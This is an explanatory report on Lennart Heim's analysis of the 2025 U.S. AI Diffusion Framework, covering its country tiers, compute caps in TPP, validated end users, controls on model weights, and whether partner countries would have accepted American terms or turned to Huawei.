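# Lennart Heim's Analysis of the AI Diffusion Framework: Can Export Controls Build a U.S.-Led AI Ecosystem?

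## What did the AI Diffusion Framework require?

The AI Diffusion Framework was a U.S. export control rule that set terms for sending advanced AI chips to every country. The Biden administration issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. The next day Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, an American policy research organization, published *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The paper explains how the rule worked and considers, as an open question, whether export controls could create a global AI ecosystem led by the United States.

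Training and running AI models takes compute, the computing power of specialized chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the best chips, so the US government can influence who gets them. It does this through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS requires sellers to get a licence for certain products, destinations or buyers, and announces in advance how it will judge applications. It seldom bans a product outright.

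### The controls before 2025

BIS first controlled exports of AI chips in October 2022, when it required a licence to ship the most capable ones, and computers containing them, to China. It also put controls on the machines that make such chips. BIS said it was worried that China would use the chips to modernize its military and run mass surveillance.

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised those rules' provisions on chips and computers. BIS changed the technical thresholds and extended the licence requirement to more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Sellers now also needed a licence to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a country under a U.S. arms embargo, wherever that company took delivery.

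Two gaps remained. The first was diversion, in which lawfully exported chips end up with a forbidden user. In most of the world, a buyer with no visible Chinese parent still needed no licence, so BIS had little record of who bought chips or where they went next. BIS cited public reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. The second gap was remote access. A data center in Malaysia could buy chips without a licence and rent them over the internet to a customer in Shanghai without exporting any to China, because the chips stayed in Malaysia.

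The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the licence requirement worldwide but exempted trade that the bureau considered low-risk. While earlier controls had tried to keep even small numbers of chips from a few countries, the framework focused on large numbers of chips going anywhere, because training the most advanced models requires large clusters.

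### Three groups of countries

The rule sorted the world into three groups, which commentators soon called tiers, though BIS did not use the word.

Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 partners. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies in Tier 1 could keep buying chips without a licence after signing a one-time certificate about how they would use them. The exemption depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where it was located, so the Paris subsidiary of an Emirati company did not qualify.

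Tier 3 covered the arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran, plus Macau. BIS kept its existing strict rules for these destinations, with a presumption that it would deny a licence.

All other countries fell into Tier 2, including India, Brazil, Singapore, Israel, Switzerland, Poland and some other members of the European Union. Several of these governments protested their placement. Most of the rule's provisions were designed to manage this middle group.

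### How the rule counted chips

Press accounts usually gave the limits in chips. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, puts the cap at 50,000 GPUs per country, for example. The rule itself contains no such number. BIS wrote its limits in total processing performance (TPP), so that one limit could cover chips of different speeds. The formula is:

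TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula includes a 2 because each step counts as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time, has a peak of about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That figure already includes the factor of two, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The TPP is the same at 16 bits, because the H100 runs half as fast on numbers twice as long. BIS seems to have used 15,825 when drafting the rule, since each of its quarterly limits for approved companies, divided by that number, is a multiple of 10,000. The conversions below also use 15,825.

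| Limit | TPP in the rule | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| Country cap, doubled | 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
| National VEU, per company per country, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| National VEU, end of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| National VEU, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

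The worldwide licence requirement covered data center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some slower ones with high processing power for their size. An H100 has more than three times that TPP. Chips faster than the H100 use up more of any limit, so the number of physical chips a country could import would have fallen with each new generation.

Total processing performance (TPP) measures only a chip's arithmetic performance. Nvidia's H200 and H100 have the same TPP, so they count the same toward the 2025 caps, but the H200 has faster memory, which matters a good deal when a model is answering users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) later limited both TPP and memory bandwidth in its licensing threshold for sales to China.

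### Three ways to ship chips to Tier 2

The simplest was an exception for small orders. A university or start-up could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips in a calendar year without a licence. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer, without a distributor, and collect a signed statement that the buyer had not used up the year's allowance. BIS applied the limit to the ultimate parent company, so a firm could not raise it by founding subsidiaries. These orders did not count toward the country's cap, which covered only licensed chips.

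A larger order needed an ordinary licence. BIS would presume approval until the chips licensed to a country reached a cap of 790 million TPP, and refuse after that. The cap covered the total for 2025 through 2027 and excluded chips delivered earlier. Every Tier 2 country had the same cap, so India could import as much under ordinary licences as Malta. A government that gave Washington assurances about protecting the chips could have its cap raised by up to 100%. Applicants had to attach a purchase order for the volume they wanted, which made it harder to reserve part of the cap speculatively. Licences generally expired after a year.

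The third route was to become a validated end user (VEU), a company that BIS approves in advance to receive chips without a licence for each shipment. BIS had opened this status to data centers in October 2024, and the Diffusion Framework split it into two types.

A company could be a Universal VEU only if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Tier 1. One approval let it build data centers anywhere in Tier 1 or Tier 2, but it had to notify BIS 180 days before chips went to a new site. BIS promised to decide complete applications within 30 days and to add no conditions beyond the published list.

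A company from any country outside Tier 3 could become a National VEU. It needed a separate approval for each country in which it wanted to operate, and BIS could add requirements based on the location's risks. BIS also limited how many chips the company could have in each country, raising the limit quarterly from 40,000 H100 equivalents in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. These company limits were separate from the country cap, and several National VEUs could operate in the same country, each with a full allowance. BIS set the limits to stay about a year, or one generation, behind the size of the cluster it expected the most advanced models to need.

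Under the main regulation, Washington "may" seek assurances from the host government before it approves a National VEU, but the annex of VEU guidelines makes an arrangement between the two governments a condition of eligibility. For a company in a country with no such arrangement, eligibility would have depended on how BIS read the two provisions.

### What validated end users owed in return

Both kinds of VEU took on the same core duties, and these went well beyond a promise not to resell chips.

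The company had to report its chips to BIS twice a year, facility by facility, including any it had lost, damaged or sold. It also had to keep records for five years and let BIS inspect its records and premises. A National VEU also had to give BIS its customer list and explain how it would verify that chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how quickly the machines respond to nearby secure servers, since a long delay would indicate that a chip had been moved far away.

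BIS based its security requirements on the U.S. government's own standards. Data centers had to meet FedRAMP High, the level the government requires of cloud providers that handle its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, unless the site had an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. The company also had to vet staff who entered unescorted and turn away anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of a Tier 3 country.

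The limits on Chinese suppliers and partners were probably the hardest requirements for companies in Tier 2 to meet. A VEU had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or advanced networking equipment from any company based in Tier 3, or on equipment that the U.S. telecoms regulator lists as a security risk, such as equipment from Huawei and ZTE. It had to report joint ventures with Tier 3 companies and all but very small investments from them. It also had to follow U.S. rules on investing in Chinese technology as if it were an American firm. These conditions covered the rest of the company's business as well as its data centers. If the company breached them, BIS could withdraw its approval in one country or worldwide.

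### Where a Universal VEU could put its chips

Universal VEUs had no fixed ceiling on their compute. BIS instead limited how they could distribute it across countries, counting all covered chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. They had to keep at least 75% in Tier 1 and no more than 7% in any single Tier 2 country. Companies based in the United States also had to keep at least half of their total there.

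A U.S. cloud provider that owns one million H100 equivalents must keep 500,000 in the United States. It may put at most 250,000 in Tier 2, with no more than 70,000 in any one country, so it needs at least four Tier 2 countries to use the whole allowance. The remaining 250,000 can go anywhere in Tier 1. A Japanese provider of the same size would face the same Tier 2 limits but would not have to build in Japan.

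A cloud company based in India could not have become a Universal VEU. As a National VEU, it could have held 100,000 H100 equivalents in India by the end of 2025 and 320,000 in 2027. That is more than the American provider could have placed there, and the American company would have needed about 4.6 million worldwide for its 7% share to reach 320,000. Within a single country, the rule could therefore leave more room for a domestic company than for any one foreign entrant.

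The American provider can expand into another country by giving notice, and for every 100 chips it adds in Tier 1, it can add up to 33 in Tier 2. The Indian company must apply separately for each country, may have to wait for a diplomatic arrangement, and faces a fixed cap. To own a million H100 equivalents in 2027, it would need approvals in four countries. Without VEU status, it would share India's 50,000 with every other licensed buyer. Heim thought such terms favoured U.S. hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google that already run data centers worldwide.

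### Model weights and rented compute

The rule also introduced the first export controls on AI models. Model weights are the numbers that encode what a model has learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A thief can copy them in moments, and BIS reasoned that a single leak might be impossible to undo. It therefore required a licence to export the weights of any closed model (one whose developer has not published its weights) trained with 10^26 operations or more.

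The rule includes a method for counting training operations. In a simple network with N weights, each piece of training data (for a language model, a fragment of a word) takes about 2N operations on the way forward through the network and 4N on the way back, when training adjusts the weights. Training on D pieces therefore takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a model with one trillion weights would cross the threshold at about 17 trillion pieces. BIS also tried to close a loophole. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data that another model had generated, the developer had to count the operations spent generating it, and in some cases those spent training the other model.

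Companies based in Tier 1 could hold controlled weights at any facility outside Tier 3 that met the main VEU security standards. BIS would presume denial for anyone else. The control also covered weights produced abroad on chips subject to U.S. export rules.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were exempt. BIS judged that for now their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks, and it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations. The exemption extended to some closed models as well: if a closed model took less training than it would take to match the best open one, its weights needed no licence, because nobody would bother to steal them. The threshold would thus have risen whenever open models improved. A developer could also train an open model further and keep the result private without a licence, so long as the extra work stayed within 2.5 × 10^25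 operations or a quarter of the training total, whichever was higher. (BIS's introduction to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the control list entry, which is the binding text, has 2.5.)

The framework used the same threshold to restrict remote access. A VEU could not train a model above it in a Tier 2 data center, or rent out chips for such training to a customer based outside Tier 1. Buyers in Tier 1 had to certify that they would not rent out chips for that purpose either. BIS also warned cloud companies that training such a model for a customer based outside Tier 1 could make them accomplices if the customer then took the weights abroad without a licence. All these customers could still use models over the internet and rent chips to run models. The framework therefore closed the remote access gap in the earlier controls only for the largest training runs.

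It is less clear how well the chip caps would have kept Tier 2 countries behind the frontier. BIS wrote that its licensing policy would let users there develop any model "short of the frontier". But 50,000 H100s, running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, perform 10^26 operations in about two months, so a country that put its whole cap in one data center could have trained a model at the threshold. (With the 1,700 chips allowed under the small-order exception, the same run would take nearly five years.) The cap would have kept such a country behind only to the extent that leading developers moved on to much larger runs, which BIS expected.

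### When the rule applied

Accounts of the rule often confuse its dates. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced it on 13 January 2025, and it took legal effect the same day. However, in a notice about a public briefing, BIS (2025) wrote that the rule was first posted for public inspection on 10 January. The official text appeared in the Federal Register, the U.S. government's journal of regulations, on 15 January.

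Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, which was 120 days after publication according to *Advanced Compute Resources*, a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) web page for exporters. BIS also accepted public comments until that date. VEUs had until 15 January 2026 to meet three of the security requirements, which covered data center standards, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting.

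No one had to comply with the requirements due to take effect on 15 May. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply those requirements.

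## How did Heim think export controls could build an ecosystem?

Export controls normally keep goods away from an adversary. Heim considered whether they could also lead friendly and neutral countries to build their AI on American infrastructure. The paper's introduction, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND Perspectives on AI Safety and Governance*, describes the problem of how the United States and its partners could stay ahead in AI, limit the security risks and spread useful technology at the same time. In Heim's reading, the framework pursued these goals by using compute as a "strategic leverage point", and it positioned Tier 1 compute providers to lead worldwide.

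Both claims are in the paper. In two podcast interviews the same week, Heim explained the reasoning that connects them: ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* and the Lawfare podcast's *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025). The steps below come from the interviews unless credited to the paper.

### Why compute gives a government leverage

AI development needs data, algorithms and compute. Heim told Frazier and colleagues that compute is the only physical product of the three, which makes it the one a government can control. Anyone can copy a dataset or reuse a published algorithm, but chips come from a few factories and officials can count them at a border. Heim said that all three are necessary, like the ingredients of a cake, and did not claim that compute matters most.

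Developers can sometimes make up for a shortage of chips with better algorithms. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), whom Frazier interviewed alongside Heim, had seen reports that DeepSeek trained it on about 2,000 Nvidia chips for some $6 million. Heim thought this might fit the long-running trend of developers getting more out of the same compute every year. Companies with far more chips can use the same methods, so efficiency gains alone do not eliminate their advantage.

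Compute also matters after training. AI companies had recently found that models do better when they reason for longer before answering, and Heim cited a test in which a single puzzle took more than $20,000 of compute. A chip shortage therefore limits how widely a country can use its models, as well as how many it can train. The limit on use may matter more for an ecosystem, since most foreign customers want to use a model rather than train one.

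This gives Washington leverage only if buyers cannot go elsewhere. In the same interview, Heim argued that they could not at the time, because the leading chips were American designs made with American tools, and all the allies involved in producing them were in Tier 1. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, likewise judged that most of the world's AI compute was already in the United States and that American companies dominated the cloud market. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, cites industry data placing over half of AI data center capacity in the United States and over three quarters in Tier 1.

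These proportions match the minimum shares that the rule set for American cloud companies. Heim told ChinaTalk that the government had surely checked the numbers first, and that it aimed to keep compute distributed roughly as it was. The worry was that cash-rich Gulf states would draw data centers away. Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant on the same podcast, compared this with chip manufacturing, in which the American share fell from nearly 40% in 1990 to less than 20% while Asian governments paid companies to build factories. On this account, an American-led ecosystem already existed, and the rule only had to make sure that new demand went to the companies leading it.

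### Why the terms favoured Tier 1 providers

Under these terms, a government in Southeast Asia that wanted a large AI data center could usually get one fastest by letting a Universal VEU such as Microsoft build and run it. If the government bought the chips itself, it would soon use up the country cap, and a local cloud company would wait longer for approval.

Heim described this to Frazier and colleagues as a key mechanism of the rule and thought it clearly served American interests. He trusted Microsoft more than a state-backed local builder to run a data center in the United Arab Emirates. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* gives a similar account, in which the VEU programme keeps American and allied firms the preferred partners for building data centers.

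Heim acknowledged that this preference would disadvantage new and smaller cloud companies, which would struggle with the security requirements. The largest companies already met most of them. Heim noted that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was confident the company could comply, and joked that Smith should be delighted because the government had just told Microsoft to build everywhere.

American companies might not have been able to meet all the demand. Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis told ChinaTalk that Western countries were short of data center space, so they would not have had room for many of the chips that Tier 2 buyers could no longer get. Universal VEUs could build in Tier 2, but only within their 25% allowance. Some customers might have ended up with no new compute, which would have done little to tie them to American technology.

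### From governing chips to governing their use

Sellers have little idea what happens to a chip after they deliver it. Goodrich recounted reports that buyers had built a data center for Nvidia to inspect when it wanted to confirm that its chips were there, then packed up the chips and shipped them out after the inspection.

Heim told ChinaTalk that governments should shift attention from the chips, which people can smuggle, to the computing power and who is using it. The shift matters most for remote access, because a cloud company knows which customers rent its machines and deals with them continuously. If BIS also has a continuing relationship with that company, it can learn about misuse long after the sale and act on it.

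The operator also protects model weights. AI companies often want to run their models near foreign customers, to shorten delays or comply with local data laws, which means keeping a copy of the weights in a data center abroad. Heim compared stealing weights to stealing chips, because a thief gets the product of all the computing that went into training. The thief would still need some chips to run the model, but far fewer than it took to train it. The rule's security requirements matter to Heim's argument because running American models in more countries creates more places from which someone could steal the weights.

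Finally, the operator can cut a customer off. An Emirati company that owns its chips can keep using them after a dispute with Washington, but one that rents them from Microsoft could lose access quickly. Heim compared this to the banking system, which gives people access on demand but can also shut them out, and called it "weaponized interdependence". TRENDS Research & Advisory's *The Compute Hierarchy* credits the concept to the scholars Farrell and Newman. The term refers to the power a state gains when others depend on a network whose central points it controls.

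Heim acknowledged to Frazier and colleagues that a country that would once have received chips now gets only computing power, with more conditions attached. Heim's practical defence was that even leading AI developers mostly use their chips through the cloud, and that few countries had ever planned to build a cluster large enough to hit the limits. This answers the complaint that the rule would disrupt ordinary business, but it would be less persuasive to a government that wants its own data center so that no foreigner can switch it off.

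The rule's limits on Chinese suppliers and partners added to this dependence. Heim said in the same interview that a company joining the American ecosystem could not keep "a foot in both camps". Many companies in Tier 2 had bought Chinese networking equipment because it was cheap, and CSIS expected replacing it to be difficult and expensive. That expense could have discouraged companies from applying, but a company that had already paid it would have had a strong reason to stay, since going back to Chinese suppliers would have meant paying to replace its equipment again and losing its approval.

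### Microsoft and G42

Heim's main example in both interviews was the partnership between Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. The two wanted to build data centers in the United Arab Emirates, where each shipment of advanced chips had needed its own licence since October 2023. Microsoft would have to apply to send chips to a data center there, and G42 would have to apply separately to import a chip from the American company Cerebras.

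Officials could attach conditions to each licence and negotiated those conditions in private. Egan told Frazier and colleagues that Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, was closely involved in setting the terms for G42. Heim did not know the exact terms but expected that the U.S. government had asked for some independence from Chinese technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported in December that the Biden administration had approved the deal while its plan for country caps was still pending.

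Heim thought this case showed officials that they needed a general policy. Without one, they would have to make a separate decision about the Emirates, then Saudi Arabia, and so on for every large project. The framework replaced much of this case-by-case review with published terms and, for companies like Microsoft, a single approval. Heim told ChinaTalk that this might reduce the number of licenses, even though the rule covered far more of the world, and would let a short-staffed BIS concentrate on the largest data centers.

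Egan thought the openness was a big change, since governments usually make such national security decisions in private. CSIS also expected the Emirates to welcome the clarity after months of negotiation. But the published terms gave much more certainty to Microsoft than to G42, because BIS could still add conditions to a National VEU approval. G42 would have known the minimum requirements in advance but would probably still have had to negotiate.

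### Denying China compute and binding partners

Heim's argument combines the aim of denying advanced compute to China and other adversaries with the aim of making everyone else rely on American infrastructure. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) lists these separately among the rule's purposes and explains that the second was urgent because Washington wanted countries to commit before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative.

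The same measure often serves both aims. When an American company runs a data center in Malaysia, local customers come to depend on it, and BIS gets an operator that counts its chips and is subject to American law. Removing Chinese equipment makes spying harder and also takes business away from a rival. If every foreign data center were like this, Washington would have little reason to choose between the two aims.

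Binding partners to a U.S.-led ecosystem and preventing chip diversion call for different decisions about how many chips to send abroad. Binding partners means building many data centers in their countries. But CSIS points out that every new site creates another opportunity for diversion, and that cloud companies choose sites for cheap power and generous subsidies, with little regard for national security. Oracle, an American cloud company, planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS calculated would probably take it over the 7% limit for a single Tier 2 country. The rule would then have stopped an American company from building infrastructure for a country that wanted it. But Patel told ChinaTalk that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was one of Oracle's top customers and was probably behind some of the growth in Malaysia. The data centers could therefore have strengthened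 Malaysia's ties to the United States while also giving a Chinese company access to computing power.

The power to cut customers off creates a second conflict, because it is useful against an adversary but also gives partners a reason to depend less on the United States. CNAS (2025) later concluded that the rule had clearly shown other countries that Washington was willing and able to control their access to compute. Egan had already warned Frazier and colleagues that governments with control over a supply chain normally use it in private, and that announcing it would offend the countries concerned. Heim put more weight on the practical effects, which seemed small for most countries, but also told ChinaTalk that it would be wrong to think the United States could have the best of both worlds without any downside.

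### What the rule did not reach

The largest gap was remote access. The rule governed where chips were and who ultimately controlled them, but Heim told Frazier and colleagues that it governed remote use "only a tiny bit". This is a problem for the argument that governments should control the use of compute. The framework would have put more of the world's chips in the hands of companies that can check their customers, but outside the largest training runs it gave those companies few new reasons to refuse Chinese customers. In May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that Chinese companies could still legally rent compute from clouds in the United States and in third countries. The framework is better understood as a step toward controls on use, because it would have identified the operators that such controls must work through.

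Another gap was the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold in China. Its arithmetic performance was low enough that exporting it didn't require a licence, but it was good at running models that had already been trained. Heim told ChinaTalk that anyone could buy as many as they liked, although he understood that exporters had to notify BIS because of the chip's fast memory. Goodrich expected some developing countries to buy H20s to avoid the licensing process. Those countries would have remained Nvidia customers, but they would have obtained compute without going through an American cloud company. The H20 became more useful as models began to reason for longer, and Heim thought that export controls would need to cover it.

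Heim also pointed out that the rule could not set security standards for domestic activity, because moving a chip within the United States is not an export. Developers train and run most leading models in the United States, so the new requirements did not cover most of the valuable weights. Heim believed that most American data centers met similar general security standards, but he knew of no equivalent requirements for protecting weights. Hackers can steal weights remotely, so a Chinese intelligence service that found a data center in Abu Dhabi too well protected could try to take the same model from one in Virginia.

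The last problem would have grown with time, because chips improve exponentially and any fixed threshold will eventually catch ordinary products. Heim told ChinaTalk that Apple's most powerful computer chips might one day cross the threshold for AI chips. Officials would then have to decide whether such chips were dangerous enough to control. Heim said they should raise the threshold if AI turned out to be fairly safe, but that faster progress might justify keeping it. Either way, someone would have to keep reviewing it, because an export control is a "blunt tool" that affects more and more products as AI spreads.

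Improving chips would have affected the country cap differently. CSIS calculated that the cap would cover only about 13,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and concluded that it would become more restrictive over time. Those chips would still provide as much computing power as 50,000 H100s, but the country's compute would have shrunk relative to the leading American clusters, which had no fixed ceiling. This would have served the goal of denying compute but made it harder to bind partners, because the deal Washington offered them would have become less attractive each year.

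### Total compute and the gap between models

Heim returned to the purpose of export controls in April 2025, while the framework was still due to take effect. DeepSeek's success had convinced many people that the controls on China were failing. In *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a RAND commentary first published by ChinaTalk, Heim predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. He argued that this would matter less than people thought, because the United States had far more total compute.

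Heim argued that training a leading model takes only a fraction of a country's compute, so China could keep up by concentrating its limited supply on a few important models. However, it would have fewer companies at the frontier, run fewer experiments and serve fewer users. He compared China to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can make one excellent product but cannot make it in large numbers or try out many others.

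Heim suggested thinking of AI systems as employees who can discover drugs, manage deliveries or do more AI research. The number a country can put to work depends on its compute. By Heim's figures, the United States had 77% of compute and China 12%, a ratio of a little over six to one, although his commentary also gives a figure of roughly ten to one. With either ratio, the United States could put more AI systems to work than China, as long as both countries get similar amounts of useful work out of each chip and American companies find enough work for theirs.

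This gives the ecosystem argument a firmer basis than a lead in model quality could. A country short of compute has little to spare for foreign customers, whether it wants to sell them AI services or chips, and Heim wrote that this limited China's soft power. An American company with plenty of compute can serve customers abroad from data centers at home. Heim had told ChinaTalk in January that the delay over long distances is not much of a problem for the largest models. Washington could therefore draw countries that were content to rent compute into its ecosystem without sending them many chips.

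The commentary also shows how much depended on enforcement. In 2024 it emerged that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most leading chips, had made around three million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese intermediary. Heim estimated that these dies gave China as much compute as a million H100s, twenty times the framework's basic cap for a Tier 2 country. Even the highest estimates of smuggling were usually in the tens of thousands of chips. The framework's country caps and VEU conditions applied to buyers of finished chips, so they would have done little to stop TSMC from making dies for Huawei. Heim listed other mistakes, including thresholds in the 2022 rules that let Nvidia sell slightly modified chips to China, and months of delay before officials acted on the H20.

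Heim still believed that the controls had slowed China substantially and might have more effect as training runs grew. China might need 300,000 of Huawei's best chips, plus extra electricity and engineering, to match a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s. The forecast about models was slightly early. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) put China a few months behind in July 2026. This gap fits Heim's view that export controls cannot prevent a rival from building a few excellent models, but we cannot tell from it whether the country with more compute will also win more customers worldwide.

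## Would partner countries have accepted the terms or turned to China?

Heim's argument depends on whether companies and governments in Tier 2 would have accepted American conditions to get American chips. Acceptance would have drawn them into a U.S.-led ecosystem, but if they had bought from China or built their own alternatives, American companies would have lost customers and Washington would have gained no influence. BIS never applied the rule's main requirements, so there is no direct evidence of how buyers would have responded. The indirect evidence is what they were buying in early 2025, how governments and companies reacted to the terms, and what Huawei has offered them since.

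### Could Chinese chips have filled the gap?

Heim told Frazier and colleagues that the most common criticism was that China would supply Tier 2 if American companies could not. To test this, he searched a database of AI models kept by the research group Epoch AI. It listed about 800 models and gave the training hardware for about 250, of which only two were trained on Huawei's Ascend AI chips. (In the ChinaTalk interview the totals were about 700 and 260, again with two trained on Ascends.) CSIS added that 31 Chinese organizations in the database relied on Nvidia hardware, so even developers in China mostly used American chips when they could get them.

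A colleague of Heim's had also looked worldwide for data centers that used Chinese AI chips and found few. Goodrich told ChinaTalk that nobody had found one outside China that ran entirely on Chinese-made chips and had the power of at least 10,000 H100s.

This is good evidence that Huawei had hardly any foreign AI business in January 2025, but the hardware behind about two thirds of the models was unknown. The database also records which chips trained a model, while many government projects mainly need chips to run models. The biggest limitation is that most Tier 2 buyers could still get Nvidia chips freely, so their purchases don't show what they would have done once they reached a cap.

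Huawei's limited output is a better reason to doubt that China could have filled the gap. CSIS put the speed of the Ascend 910B at 280 to 400 trillion operations a second, compared with 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's newest chips. It also cited a projection that China would have made 1.8 million Ascends by the end of 2025, while American companies would have installed 14.3 million faster chips in the United States alone. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so Huawei would have had to export roughly 125,000 to 175,000 910Bs, or 7% to 10% of the projected total, to match one country's basic cap of 50,000 H100s. It could have done this for one or two countries, but not for all of Tier 2.

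Chinese companies also wanted those chips, and Goodrich told ChinaTalk that Huawei was struggling to fill orders from Baidu and Tencent. Most AI developers write their programs for Nvidia's software, and Goodrich doubted that a cloud company in Thailand could rewrite everything for Huawei's. But he said China could get around the shortage if Chinese companies used more of Nvidia's H20s at home. That would free some Ascends for a few prominent foreign projects, which Beijing could cite as proof that the American rule had failed.

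Rhodium Group was less sure that the shortage would last. It cited press reports that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's Ascend chips, had raised the share of usable chips on its production line from 20% to 40% in a year, which would double output without any new machines. Rhodium suggested watching Chinese investment in foreign data centers. Huawei had already built several, mainly in the Middle East and North Africa, but none had the hardware to run AI.

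By 2026 Huawei was competing for foreign AI projects. Patrick (2026) reported in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* that the head of Huawei's Latin American cloud business said in June the company might deploy its Ascend AI chips there. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported in September that Huawei was exploring Malaysia and Egypt as markets, although its chips still trailed Nvidia's best and its next model, the Ascend 960, would not go on sale until 2027.

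In the most advanced known case, Malaysia's government is considering Huawei's Ascend 910C for a $494 million project that would keep sensitive data inside the country, according to *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*, Telecompaper's summary of a Bloomberg report. Malaysia had not announced a supplier by 8 September (Wang, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*). A Ukrainian version of the Bloomberg report, Сизов (2026), *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*, adds that Huawei is also bidding to build a data center for Egypt's government and that the Trump administration is working on a counter-offer.

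Heim's finding has therefore held up better than the conclusion he drew from it. Malaysia would be the first foreign government known to choose Chinese AI chips over American ones, so none was known to have done so in the 20 months after Heim's search. But the absence of Chinese installations no longer implies that China has made no offers. Heim had warned ChinaTalk that the policy would most likely fail if officials assumed that conditions in January 2025 would last, and he wanted the intelligence agencies to keep checking.

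The framework's caps did not push Malaysia toward Huawei, because BIS had abandoned them more than a year earlier. The project might not have reached the cap anyway. CSIS priced 50,000 H100s at about $1.25 billion, so $494 million would buy fewer than 20,000. The project's stated purpose is control over national data, and a country that wants this may be reluctant to rent from Microsoft, however much compute it offers. Southeast Asia may soon test more directly whether buyers turn to China when American chips are scarce. The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026) reported the halt in late November, after new controls meant to stop Chinese access to AI technology in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

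China can also compete by offering AI models, which need no factories. A week after BIS announced the rule, DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model and offered access to it for about 4% of what OpenAI charged for a comparable model. Rhodium Group thought R1's rapid adoption already undermined the assumption that the world would build on American models. But American cloud companies also offered DeepSeek's models, so a customer in Brazil could run a Chinese model on Nvidia chips in an American data center. The US government would keep its leverage over that customer's compute, but American AI developers would lose the sale.

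### Would ranking countries have cost trust?

Janet Egan and Heim disagreed about how much it would matter that the rule offended other countries. Heim told Frazier and colleagues that the rule gave "bad vibes" but that most of the world could carry on as usual, because few countries had planned clusters near the cap. Goodrich made a similar point to ChinaTalk. The fastest American supercomputer for modelling nuclear weapons has 44,000 GPUs, and the rule would have let any Tier 2 country build one of that size.

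Egan agreed that the immediate practical effects were small and noted that the exception for small orders made some purchases easier. But Egan objected to announcing the controls so publicly and insisted that "perception matters".

The practical effects were also less even than Heim suggested. The cap applied to a whole country, so it should be compared with all the clusters that the country's companies planned to build. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, calculated that a single cloud company could use up a country's cap with one purchase of about $1 billion. CSIS expected Malaysia's data center capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half of it suited to the newest Nvidia chips. India planned about 3,000 megawatts. Few countries would have reached the limit, as Heim correctly said, but those few were investing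 the most in AI, so a U.S.-led ecosystem needed them most.

CSIS also objected to the reasoning itself. A country that was never going to win the AI race could still object to being forbidden to try, and even a government with no plans for a large cluster might resent a rule that deliberately kept it behind.

In Europe, the ranking could offend governments that had little reason to want Chinese chips. Ten of the European Union's 27 members were in Tier 1, and Egan noted the European Commission's complaint that this division broke up the single market. The limits also depended on where a company was headquartered, so a Polish cloud company could not have avoided them by building data centers in Germany. CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to feel the slight "bitterly", since they had strongly supported American security policy after Russia invaded Ukraine. It inferred that Washington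 had judged countries on how well they could enforce export controls, as well as on loyalty.

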